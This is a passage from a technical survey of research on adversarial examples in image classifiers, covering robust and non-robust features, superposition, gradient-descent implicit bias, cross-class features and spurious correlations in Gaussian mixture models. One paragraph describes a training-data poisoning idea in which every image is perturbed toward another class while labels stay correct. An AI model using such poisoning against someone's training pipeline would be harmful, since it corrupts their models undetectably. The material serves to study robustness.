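Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time, but they hardly affected other networks, which learned almost nothing from them about the true classes. Nakkiran calls such adversarial examples "bugs" of a single network. Crawford and colleagues repeated the retraining test with the same type of attack and got 7.8% accuracy on the true labels, again below chance.

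Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, removing a network's bugs won't make it robust. They added that Nakkiran's dataset fits the trend from the five architectures, since other networks also learn nothing from perturbations that don't transfer. The reply is sound, but it makes the original claim narrower than many readers thought.

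The table also weakens the claim that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones, for which Engstrom and colleagues cite the 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence. Nakkiran's ordinary ℓ∞ attack reversed the result, giving 23.7% for the true class and 40.4% for the next one. Which features dominate therefore depends on details such as the norm and strength of the attack.

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no non-robust features under any reasonable definition based on the data alone. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are close to -1 or +1, so a simple linear classifier can withstand an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.9. But when a deep network was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image.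 Fitting the wrong labels requires the network's output to change abruptly between very similar images. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, because it had not yet fitted those labels.

According to Nakkiran, the definition by Ilyas and colleagues can't distinguish this dataset from one with fragile features. For any robust feature, there is another function that has the same values on the data but changes abruptly just outside it. This function counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset contains such features. The relabelling experiment is a stricter test because it checks whether networks can learn a pattern from perturbations and then use it on ordinary images.

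The relabelling result also suggests a way to attack a network through its training data. Nakkiran points out that an attacker could perturb every training image towards the next class and leave all the labels correct. The training set would look normal to anyone who inspected it, but by symmetry, a network trained on it should give 43.7% of ordinary test images the label of the preceding class.

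### Usefulness under other ways of learning

Li and colleagues objected to measuring usefulness only with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labels. They argued that a truly useful feature should also help under other training methods, and tested three that don't use labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image.
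- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images.

Following Ilyas and colleagues, they built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They trained a network on each version without labels, then used the labels to train a linear classifier on the network's representations. They divided the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images.

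On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every method, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features kept 64.5% with supervised learning but 14% with the diffusion model and 7% with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, and compared them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images to trigger a certain label.

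Attacks showed a similar division: adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same architecture. The division was not absolute. On a contrastively trained network, attacking the training objective lowered accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed an image's representation away from its original value, lowered it to 33.2%, and attacking the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%.

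These results limit what one can infer about non-robust features, but they don't show that the features are useless for classification. Training without labels does little to preserve a faint pattern, however well that pattern predicts the class. In the earlier two-feature Gaussian example, the low-variance feature predicts the label as well as the high-variance one but accounts for only 1% of the total variation in the input. A network trained to reconstruct the input could ignore that feature with almost no added error.

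The test also favours robust features. In the non-robust images, most of the visible content comes from a randomly picked image whose class is unrelated to the label. A network trained without labels learns mainly about that content, and the linear classifier must then predict the label from whatever else the network kept. The comparison with backdoors is also imperfect. A planted pattern doesn't occur in ordinary test images, whereas the networks in the relabelling experiment classified ordinary images correctly.

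Li and colleagues also questioned the robust dataset. Networks trained on it with the different methods had very low robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, with 3.5% for supervised learning and 0.2% in the worst case. Li and colleagues suggested that such robust features might not exist in real datasets, or at least that nobody can extract them, and that vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone.

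### How many attacks use features?

Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks rely on features that other networks also use. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights. They divided the change in the four networks' average output after the attack by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack caused no relevant change in the other networks' output, so it exploited a bug. A score near 1 means their output changed about as much as it differs between real images of the two classes.

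The following table shows the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.1 on CIFAR-10:

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

On a standard network, most successful attacks exploit bugs at the smallest perturbation budget, but almost none do at 8/255. Changing a feature apparently takes a larger perturbation than exploiting a bug, but ordinary attacks change features when the budget is large enough. This agrees with both earlier results. Ilyas and colleagues found useful features because ordinary attacks tend to use them, and Nakkiran found bugs by searching for them specifically.

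Crawford and colleagues checked their measure by altering attacked images with the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes they had used in training. After an ordinary attack at 16/255, 95% of the images kept the attacker's class. With Nakkiran's type of attack, 86% went back to their true class. Small random alterations therefore tend to undo bugs, which depend on an exact arrangement of pixels, but not features.

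The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it did not make the features more robust. The average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to alter them stayed at 0.013, about 3/255, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

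Crawford and colleagues also used the measure to explain why training on rebuilt images gives so little robustness. If rebuilding had removed the non-robust features but left the bugs, successful attacks would mostly be bugs, but at 8/255 only 9.6% of them had a score below 0.1. The network had therefore learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain none. Crawford and colleagues attribute this to the entanglement that Springer and colleagues described, in which robust features are built from useful non-robust ones. A dataset doesn't determine which function of the pixels a network computes, so a network can respond to small fragments of a robust pattern rather than the whole pattern. If this is right, the weak robustness that Li and colleagues observed shows that rebuilding images is a poor way to pass on robust features, not that such features don't exist.

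### Networks that store more features than they have dimensions

A newer explanation is based on how a network stores its features. In a layer with n numbers, at most n directions can be perpendicular to one another. A network can represent more than n features if it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps cause little interference as long as only a few features are active at a time.

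An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each one by only 0.05 makes the target feature appear stronger by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Small changes also add up in a linear classifier with many weak features, but here the 100 features need not be related to the class the attacker wants.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, using small networks that had to compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. When the features were active less often, the networks stored more of them in superposition and became more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped temporarily when features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the vulnerability and the number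 of features stored.

Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence from real image networks. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed adversarially trained networks more accurately than standard ones, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of a standard network, strong attacks increased the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis couldn't directly change the amount of superposition in these networks, so they couldn't measure how much of the vulnerability it causes.

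In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the true label after every attack, and counted an attack as successful only if the prediction changed and the true label didn't. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and their direction closely matched the one calculated from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

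So the way a network encodes its inputs can make it vulnerable even when the data don't. Stevinson and colleagues also explain transfer differently. With independent inputs, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With strongly correlated inputs, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred. This complicates the measure used by Crawford and colleagues, because an attack that fools several networks might exploit a shared pattern of interference instead of a useful feature of the data.

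The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and forced the information for the ten classes through a layer with m numbers. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how attacks would affect classes other than the original and the target, and compared these predictions with the measured effects. For m = 2, the correlation was 0.89, but standard accuracy was only 58.7%. For m = 10, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was 0.16. A strong penalty on large weights acted like a narrow layer, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The overlaps therefore predict little about attacks on a network with enough room in its last layer, although features in earlier layers may also interfere.

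Stevinson and colleagues regard superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and as an addition to explanations based on the data. Their account differs from those explanations on what makes a feature fragile. In their account, the same property of an image can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network encodes it. This is compatible with the formal definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, which apply to the function a network computes, but it conflicts with the looser idea that fragility is a fixed property of the dataset.

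Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They would then have to explain why networks trained on relabelled images learn the correct classes. A new network wouldn't learn anything about ordinary images from interference between unrelated features alone, especially with fixed targets, where the robust features indicate the wrong class. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful computations, but none of their experiments tests this.

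Adversarial training may connect the two accounts. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features, and proposes that they do so because an attack on any such feature raises the loss and because these features interfere more with others. A network that represents fewer features needs less superposition. The lower superposition that Gorton and Lewis saw in robust image networks could therefore be a result of dropping non-robust features rather than the reason those networks are robust.

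## Do neural networks learn features as the linear models predict?

The results on Gaussian data describe either the best possible classifier or a linear classifier that minimises its loss exactly. A neural network, however, usually has many settings of its weights that fit the training data equally well. Some are robust and some are not, and which one it reaches depends on the path of training. Theorists call a training method's tendency to favour some of these settings its implicit bias. They have proved that standard training of two-layer networks often produces a non-robust network, even when a robust one would be just as accurate.

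Most of the proofs are about ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. The training method is either gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, or gradient flow, an idealised version with infinitely small steps.

### Why dense features outgrow strong ones

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, divide each input into patches, much as one might cut a photograph into tiles. Every class y has a robust feature u_y and a non-robust feature v_y. These are vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Each patch contains one of the two:

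robust patch = a·u_y + Gaussian noise

non-robust patch = b·v_y + Gaussian noise

The robust feature is much stronger than the non-robust one (a is much larger than b), but it is sparse. The non-robust feature is dense: it occurs in so many patches that the sum of b³ over them is much larger than the sum of a³ over the robust patches. In a photograph of a cat, the ears fill only a few patches, while a faint fur texture may run through most of the others. The ℓ∞ budget ε is large enough to erase v_y from a patch but much smaller than a.

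Here u_y always indicates the right class, unlike the strong feature in the shifted-Gaussian model, which is sometimes wrong. A network that uses only the robust features can therefore have almost perfect standard and robust accuracy, so a classifier for this data need not be fragile. Li and Li prove that a network using only the non-robust features can also bring the standard training loss close to zero, although it fails under attack.

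They train a two-layer convolutional network. Each class i has several filters, which are weight vectors that the network applies to every patch, and the network predicts the class with the largest output:

F_i(X) = sum over filters w and patches x of φ(w·x)

The activation φ is a smoothed ReLU. It is zero for negative inputs, grows as the cube of small positive inputs and grows linearly for larger ones.

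The filters start with small random weights. During training, a filter for class i is approximately A·u_i + B·v_i, where A and B measure how much of each feature it has learned. Early on, each step of gradient descent increases them by amounts proportional to

A² × (sum of a³ over the robust patches)

B² × (sum of b³ over the non-robust patches)

The cubes appear because the slope of φ at aA is proportional to (aA)², and the patch contributes another factor of a. Growth speeds up as A and B get larger, so if one has a modest advantage, it soon far outgrows the other. In Li and Li's simulation, each input has one robust patch with a = 2 and 15 non-robust patches with b = 1, so the sums of cubes are 8 and 15. If A and B start equal, A only about doubles while B grows a hundredfold.

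By then the network classifies the training examples confidently using the non-robust features, so the loss and its gradient are close to zero. Because the gradient drives the growth of both A and B, training almost stops while the robust feature is still barely learned. The network relies on weak features here only because it learned them first, whereas in the shifted-Gaussian model relying on them was the most accurate solution.

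Which feature has the advantage depends on the activation as well as the data. If φ started as a fourth power, the sums in the simulation would be 16 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust features, so the robust feature would have a slight advantage. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the non-robust features to dominate at the power that the activation uses.

Li and Li's theorem for standard training states that, with high probability over the training set and for large d (the number of entries in a patch):

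P[ the network misclassifies X ] ≈ 0

P[ the network misclassifies X + Δ ] ≈ 1

The perturbation Δ subtracts b·v_y from every non-robust patch and adds ε times the non-robust feature of a randomly chosen other class. It doesn't depend on the trained network, so the same perturbation fools every network trained in this way. This is the same explanation of transfer as in the shifted-Gaussian model, but proved for a non-linear network.

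### What adversarial training changes

Li and Li's attack takes one gradient step that lowers the output for the true class, with each change limited to ε. If the attack removes a fraction h of a feature from the patches that contain it, the feature's growth rate is multiplied by (1 - h)³.

At first A and B are tiny, so the gradient that the adversary follows is tiny too. The attack does almost nothing, and the network begins to learn the non-robust features as in standard training. As B grows, the attack on v_y gets stronger until it cancels the feature completely, at h = 1, and B stops growing. (In the linear training game, the equilibrium attack also cancels each non-robust feature exactly.) The adversary can't cancel u_y, because the most it can remove is ε/a. In the simulation ε is 1.2, so the attack removes at most 60% of the robust feature and leaves it at least 0.4³, or 6.4%, of its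 normal growth rate. That is slow, but the loss on perturbed examples stays high until the network has learned the robust feature, so training continues. The second theorem states that at the end

P[ some Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε makes the network misclassify X + Δ ] ≈ 0

The simulation showed both phases. For about 150 epochs of adversarial training, the network had perfect standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The non-robust features then stopped growing, and robust accuracy began to rise. Someone who had stopped training at epoch 100 would have wrongly concluded that adversarial training didn't work on these data.

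Li and Li also followed larger networks during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they rebuilt images from the features of a standard network and of an adversarially trained one, then measured how well the network in training classified each kind. Under standard training, networks mainly learned the features of the standard network. Adversarial training weakened those features and strengthened the features of the adversarially trained network. The theory predicts this, but the measurement is imperfect, since Crawford and colleagues found that images rebuilt from a robust network still contain patterns that a new network can use in a non-robust way. The proof doesn't cover deep networks or multi-step attacks, which Li and Li name as the next problems to solve.

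### Clusters merged into one direction

A network can also be fragile when every feature in the data is robust. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data from k Gaussian clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the training labels give only the class, not the cluster. One class might contain clusters of cars, ships and aeroplanes, and the other clusters of cats, dogs and horses. If each centre has length 1, any two centres are about √2, or 1.41, apart, while the noise in any single direction is very small.

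A robust two-layer ReLU network exists for these data. It has one neuron per cluster, active only for inputs near that cluster's centre. Frei and colleagues proved that changing the network's prediction requires a perturbation longer than 1/8, however many clusters there are.

Gradient flow doesn't find this network. Earlier work had shown that once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow moves towards networks that meet certain necessary conditions for having the smallest possible weights while classifying every training example with a margin of at least 1. Frei and colleagues proved that every such network is almost perfectly accurate on new data, but that a perturbation of length on the order of 1/√k reverses nearly all its predictions, provided each class contains a fixed share of the clusters. The result holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, so making the network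 larger doesn't help. The same perturbation, up to sign, works for every input and every such network. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, had proved a similar result for attacks on the training examples, but only for training sets with fewer examples than input dimensions.

The distance 1/√k can be derived from a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. Its score at any centre is +1 or -1, because the other centres are perpendicular and contribute nothing. But the weight vector has length √k, so moving the input by 1/√k along it, towards the other class, brings the score to zero. With 100 clusters, that distance is 0.1. It is this small because the classifier responds to changes along all 100 centres, although the input carries information along only one. Frei and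 colleagues showed that trained ReLU networks are just as sensitive, even though they are nonlinear.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Feature Averaging* that the weights of each neuron that counts towards the positive class end up pointing along the average of the centres of all the positive clusters, and those of each neuron for the negative class along the average of the negative centres. After the first step of gradient descent from very small weights, every training example activates all the neurons of its class. The margins on different examples then stay almost equal, so every cluster adds nearly the same amount to each neuron's weights, and the neurons never specialise in individual clusters.

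The proof assumes exactly perpendicular centres, far more dimensions than clusters, very small starting weights and learning rate, and a fixed output layer. In simulations with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, averaging also occurred when the centres were only nearly perpendicular or had different lengths. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 examples didn't prevent it, so this fragility differs from the kind caused by sampling noise. Averaging did depend on small starting weights and a small learning rate. But larger starting weights don't necessarily make a network robust, because Frei and colleagues' theorem holds for any starting weights.

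### Training on finer labels

Li, Pan and colleagues proposed labelling each training example with its cluster and training the network to predict one of the k clusters. The network then adds up the probabilities of the clusters in each class to choose between the two classes. They proved that with this training each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre, and that the length of perturbation the classifier withstands no longer shrinks as the number of clusters grows.

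In their simulations the centres have a length of about 55. A classifier that averages 10 clusters fails at a perturbation length of about 17.5, and no classifier can withstand more than about 39, which is half the distance between two centres. Adversarial training with only the two class labels also partly separated the clusters. It worked best with perturbations of length 40, close to that limit, but produced slightly less robust networks than standard training on cluster labels.

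Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues constructed a network that predicts every cluster correctly but is as fragile as the averaging network, because each neuron still includes all the centres of its class. Training on finer labels works only because gradient descent doesn't lead to this network.

To test this on images, Li, Pan and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and the ten MNIST digits into odd and even. Networks trained on all ten classes made more robust two-way decisions than networks trained on the two groups, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. This supports the theory, but training on all ten classes can't be the main remedy for fragile image classifiers, because ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are already trained that way and are still very fragile after standard training. The researchers suggest even finer labels, citing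 work in which labeling the parts of each object made classifiers more robust.

### An activation that keeps clusters apart

Changing the activation can have the same effect as labelling the clusters. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed a polynomial ReLU, whose output is

max(0, w·x)^q / ‖w‖^(q-1)

For q = 1, this activation is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU output times the (q - 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. A neuron that points only roughly towards an input therefore responds much less to it.

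A short calculation shows why this discourages averaging. Suppose a class has five clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1, and a neuron's weights also have length 1. If the neuron points at one centre, its responses to the five centres add up to 1. If it points at their average, its cosine with each is 1/√5, or 0.447, and the responses add up to 5 × 0.447^q:

| Power q | Total response, pointing at one centre | Total response, pointing at the average |
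|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 1 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.45 |

Early in training from small weights, gradient flow turns each neuron towards directions in which it responds more strongly to its own class. With a ReLU, this favours the average of the class's centres, while raising the ReLU to any power above 2 favours a single centre. If the power is too large, however, the neuron hardly responds to most inputs and learns very slowly.

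Min and Vidal conjectured that ReLU networks learn the averages of the centres, while polynomial networks learn the individual centres. Li, Pan and colleagues proved the ReLU part in a slightly different setting. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved the polynomial part for Gaussian mixtures whose centres are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular to each other and of length 1.

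They first showed that no classifier can be robust to ℓ2 perturbations of length √2/2, or about 0.71. Any two centres are √2 apart, so an adversary with this budget can move inputs from either cluster to the midpoint between them. With 12 positive and 8 negative clusters, any classifier then gets at least 40% of examples wrong. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which in effect picks the nearest centre, withstands perturbations almost as long as √2/2, so high standard accuracy and robustness don't conflict on these data.

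Their main theorem is that a two-layer network with q > 2, trained by gradient flow, comes close to this limit without training on adversarial examples. Each neuron turns towards the nearest centre of its own class before its weights grow to full size. In a simulation with those 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the network with q = 3 was nearly as robust as possible. A ReLU network, a deeper ReLU network, a network with tanh activation and logistic regression were all much less robust. The critical perturbation for an averaging classifier with 20 clusters is 1/√20, or 0.22.

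The data are essentially those of Frei and colleagues, so the difference in results comes from the activation. But the theorem also requires small clusters, small starting weights, and neurons that each begin clearly closer to one centre than to the others, with at least one neuron near every centre. In many dimensions, random starting weights are almost equally far from all the centres, so they don't meet this last condition. Min and Vidal found in experiments that random starts lead to the same robust classifier, but their proof doesn't cover this case. The proof also uses a squared-error loss, whereas most classifiers are trained with a logistic loss.

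The result doesn't contradict the trade-off theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the most accurate classifier in their shifted-Gaussian model is fragile, and an activation that helps the network find it would not make the network more robust. Nor does a polynomial activation favour robust features on all data. Li and Li's activation starts out cubic, yet their network learns the non-robust features first, because the same feature v_y occurs in many patches of every input and its contributions add up along one direction. They don't add up this way in the cluster model, where each input contains only one centre.

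Whether real data resemble such clusters depends on how the data are represented. Li, Pan and colleagues found that the features a large pretrained image model (CLIP) computes for CIFAR-10 images are much more similar within a class than between classes, roughly as the cluster model assumes. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses such structure to build classifiers with guaranteed robustness. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends the theory beyond two-layer classifiers to simplified transformers that infer a classification rule from labelled examples in their input. When only the last layer is trained, the robust loss has the same form as for a linear classifier (a margin minus ε times a norm of the weights),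 and gradient flow approaches the optimal robust rule.

### Features that several classes share

In a two-class problem, a feature that both classes share equally doesn't help predict the label, so it is useless under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues. Shared features can help when there are more classes. For example, wheels don't distinguish cars from trucks, but they do distinguish both from animals. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, call such features cross-class and argue that adversarial training first learns them and later discards them.

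Their Gaussian model has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature follows N(m, σ²) in the classes that have it and is zero in the others. A linear classifier gives weight w₁ to the class-specific features and w₂ to the shared ones.

The training loss depends on whichever wrong class has the highest score. When the classifier compares a car with a truck, the feature they share cancels out, and only the one that cars share with the third class helps. The reverse holds for the comparison with the third class. The stronger rival is therefore the one for which the helpful shared feature happens to be smaller, and the smaller of two draws from N(m, σ²) averages m - σ/√π. An ℓ∞ attack costs 2ε per unit of weight, because the adversary can lower a feature of the true class and raise one of the rival. The average contributions to the margin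 are

class-specific features: w₁(m - 2ε)

shared features: w₂(m - σ/√π - 2ε)

Adversarial training drops the shared features once ε exceeds (m - σ/√π)/2, but keeps the class-specific ones until ε reaches m/2. With m = 1 and σ = 0.5, these thresholds are 0.36 and 0.5. Both kinds of feature have the same mean and variance, so the two-class rule, which compares a feature's mean shift with ε, would give them the same threshold.

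Wei and colleagues also proved that giving the shared features more weight, up to w₂ = w₁, always makes the true class more likely to outscore a given rival under attack. They conclude that adversarial training discards features that would still help. But the true class has to outscore both rivals at once. In the example with ε = 0.4, equal weights raise the chance of outscoring one given rival from 65.5% to 71.4% but lower the chance of outscoring both from 65.5% to 57.5%, so dropping the shared features is the right choice. At ε = 0.2 the shared features raise robust accuracy from 88.5% to 92.1%, but at that budget training keeps them. The model explains why shared features are more sensitive to the budget, but not why a network would discard them too early.

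The evidence for that comes from networks. Wei and colleagues measured how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributes to the correct class's output on attacked images, and compared these contributions between classes. They added up the positive cosine similarities over all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A higher total means that the network uses more shared features:

| Measure and training budget | Epoch 10 | Most robust epoch | Last epoch |
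|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, budget 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| Similarity, budget 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| Similarity, budget 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| Robust accuracy, budget 8/255 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| Robust accuracy, budget 12/255 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| Robust accuracy, budget 16/255 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

Similarity and robust accuracy rose and fell together. Wei and colleagues offer this as an explanation of robust overfitting. Ordinary training labels give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Once the loss is low, a wheel detector that also raises the score for "truck" makes the loss on pictures of cars harder to reduce, so the network relies less on the detector and memorises details of individual images instead.

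Labels that give some probability to similar classes should reduce this pressure. In knowledge distillation, where a network learns partly from the probabilities another network assigns, Wei and colleagues found little difference in similarity between the most robust epoch and the last. With a budget of 2/255, robust overfitting was mild and similarity hardly changed. These comparisons are consistent with their explanation but don't establish the direction of causation. Memorising the training images could reduce both robust accuracy and the use of shared features, and no experiment restored the shared features while leaving everything else unchanged.

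These findings are consistent with those on feature averaging, where neurons that respond to several clusters make a network fragile. An averaging neuron adds together unrelated patterns, only one of which is present in any given input, so an adversary can change its output by faintly adding or subtracting all the others. A wheel detector also responds to more than one class, but it detects a single pattern that cars and trucks share.

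## Why does standard training use a correlation that may not last?

A correlation can fail without anyone altering an input, for example when a classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows is shown a cow on a beach. Standard training uses such spurious features, much as it uses non-robust ones, because they raise accuracy on the training distribution. In a suitable Gaussian mixture, one can calculate how much weight the classifier gives a spurious feature and what happens when the feature's correlation with the label no longer holds.

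### A mixture with a spurious attribute

*On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024) gives every example two attributes, each +1 or -1. The core attribute a₁ always equals the label y. The spurious attribute a₂ equals y in a share ζ of the training examples and -y in the rest. In Waterbirds, a standard test dataset made by pasting birds onto landscapes, a₁ would be the type of bird (water or land) and a₂ the type of background.

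The classifier doesn't see the attributes themselves. It sees two noisy features, each of which can consist of several numbers:

z₁ follows N(a₁μ₁, Σ₁)

z₂ follows N(a₂μ₂, Σ₂)

The separability of a feature is mᵢ = μᵢᵀΣᵢ⁻¹μᵢ, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a cluster's centre to the midpoint between the two clusters. For a one-dimensional feature with variance 1, it is the square of the mean shift. A linear classifier that reads an attribute from its own feature is right with probability at most Φ(√mᵢ), which is 84.1% for a separability of 1 and 97.7% for a separability of 4. The spurious attribute can be the easier one to read, for example when the background fills most of a picture and the bird fills only a corner. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses the same mixture to study how adversarial perturbations affect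 reliance on the spurious attribute.

### How much weight the spurious feature gets

Within each feature, the best weights are proportional to Σᵢ⁻¹μᵢ, as in an ordinary two-class mixture. The only open question is the relative weight τ of the spurious feature:

w = (Σ₁⁻¹μ₁, τΣ₂⁻¹μ₂)

With these weights, the core feature adds m₁ to the margin on average. The spurious feature adds τm₂ if a₂ agrees with the label and subtracts τm₂ if it conflicts. The variance of the margin is m₁ + τ²m₂ in both cases, so the group accuracies are

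accuracy where a₂ agrees = Φ( (m₁ + τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

accuracy where a₂ conflicts = Φ( (m₁ - τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

(Some accuracy formulas in the main text of the 2026 paper lack a factor of ½. The ones here agree with its appendix.)

Let u₊ and u₋ be the numbers inside Φ for agreeing and conflicting examples. Accuracy on the training distribution is ζΦ(u₊) + (1-ζ)Φ(u₋). Setting its derivative with respect to τ to zero and dropping common factors gives

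ζ·φ(u₊)·(1 - τ) = (1 - ζ)·φ(u₋)·(1 + τ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The left side is the accuracy gained on agreeing examples by raising τ slightly, and the right side is the accuracy lost on conflicting ones. The ratio φ(u₊)/φ(u₋) equals exp(-2τm₁m₂/(m₁ + τ²m₂)). Dividing, taking logarithms and halving both sides then leads to the equation that Wang and Wang derived:

τ = tanh( ½ ln(ζ/(1-ζ)) - τm₁m₂/(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

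Since τ appears on both sides, one has to solve the equation numerically. The term ½ ln(ζ/(1-ζ)) is half the log-odds that the spurious attribute agrees with the label. At ζ = 0.5, the attribute carries no information about the label, and both this term and τ are zero. If this were the only term, τ would be 2ζ - 1, the correlation between the attribute and the label.

The fraction τm₁m₂/(m₁ + τ²m₂) lowers τ. A small change in the weights affects only predictions close to the decision boundary. Few examples whose two features agree lie there, because both features already indicate the right label, so putting more weight on the spurious feature corrects few mistakes. The tanh keeps τ between -1 and 1. As ζ approaches 1, so does τ, and the classifier treats the spurious feature as if it were a core one.

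### An example with a 95% correlation

Suppose ζ is 0.95, m₁ is 1 and m₂ is 4. Then τ is about 0.445. At this solution, agreeing examples are 19 times as common as conflicting ones, but their density at the boundary is 0.137 times as high. Multiplying these ratios gives effective odds of about 2.6 to 1, so τ is about (2.6 - 1)/(2.6 + 1).

The classifier correctly classifies 98.1% of examples where the correlation holds and 28.0% of those where it fails. Its accuracy is 94.6% on data like its training data, but 63.0% on a balanced population, where the attribute agrees with the label half the time. A classifier using only the core feature would score 84.1% on every group.

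| ζ | τ | Accuracy where a₂ agrees | Accuracy where a₂ conflicts | Accuracy on the training distribution | Accuracy on a balanced population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 93.7% | 65.2% | 88.0% | 79.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 96.6% | 47.9% | 91.7% | 72.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 98.1% | 28.0% | 94.6% | 63.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 98.7% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 54.6% |

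As the correlation gets stronger, the classifier performs better on data like its training data and worse on balanced data. Most of the decline on balanced data occurs at high values of ζ. Wang and Wang conclude that adding conflicting examples to a dataset helps most when it has very few of them, and hardly at all once ζ is close to 0.5.

Wang and Wang compare the two features' average contributions to the margin, τm₂/m₁, because the weight τ alone doesn't measure the harm. When this ratio exceeds 1, the classifier gets most examples wrong where the attribute conflicts with the label. The ratio is 1.78 in the original example. Swapping the separabilities, so that m₁ is 4 and m₂ is 1, raises τ to 0.69 but lowers the ratio to 0.17. Accuracy on the conflicting examples is then 94.1%, not far below the 97.7% from using the core feature alone.

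A clearer core feature lowers τ if m₂ is below m₁ + 4√(m₁ + 1) + 4, which is about 10.7 when m₁ is 1. A clearer spurious feature doesn't always do more harm. As m₂ grows without limit in the example, accuracy on conflicting examples approaches 31.8%, slightly higher than at m₂ = 4. In that limit, the spurious feature reveals the attribute perfectly, so the classifier needs only a small weight on it to use the attribute's correlation with the label.

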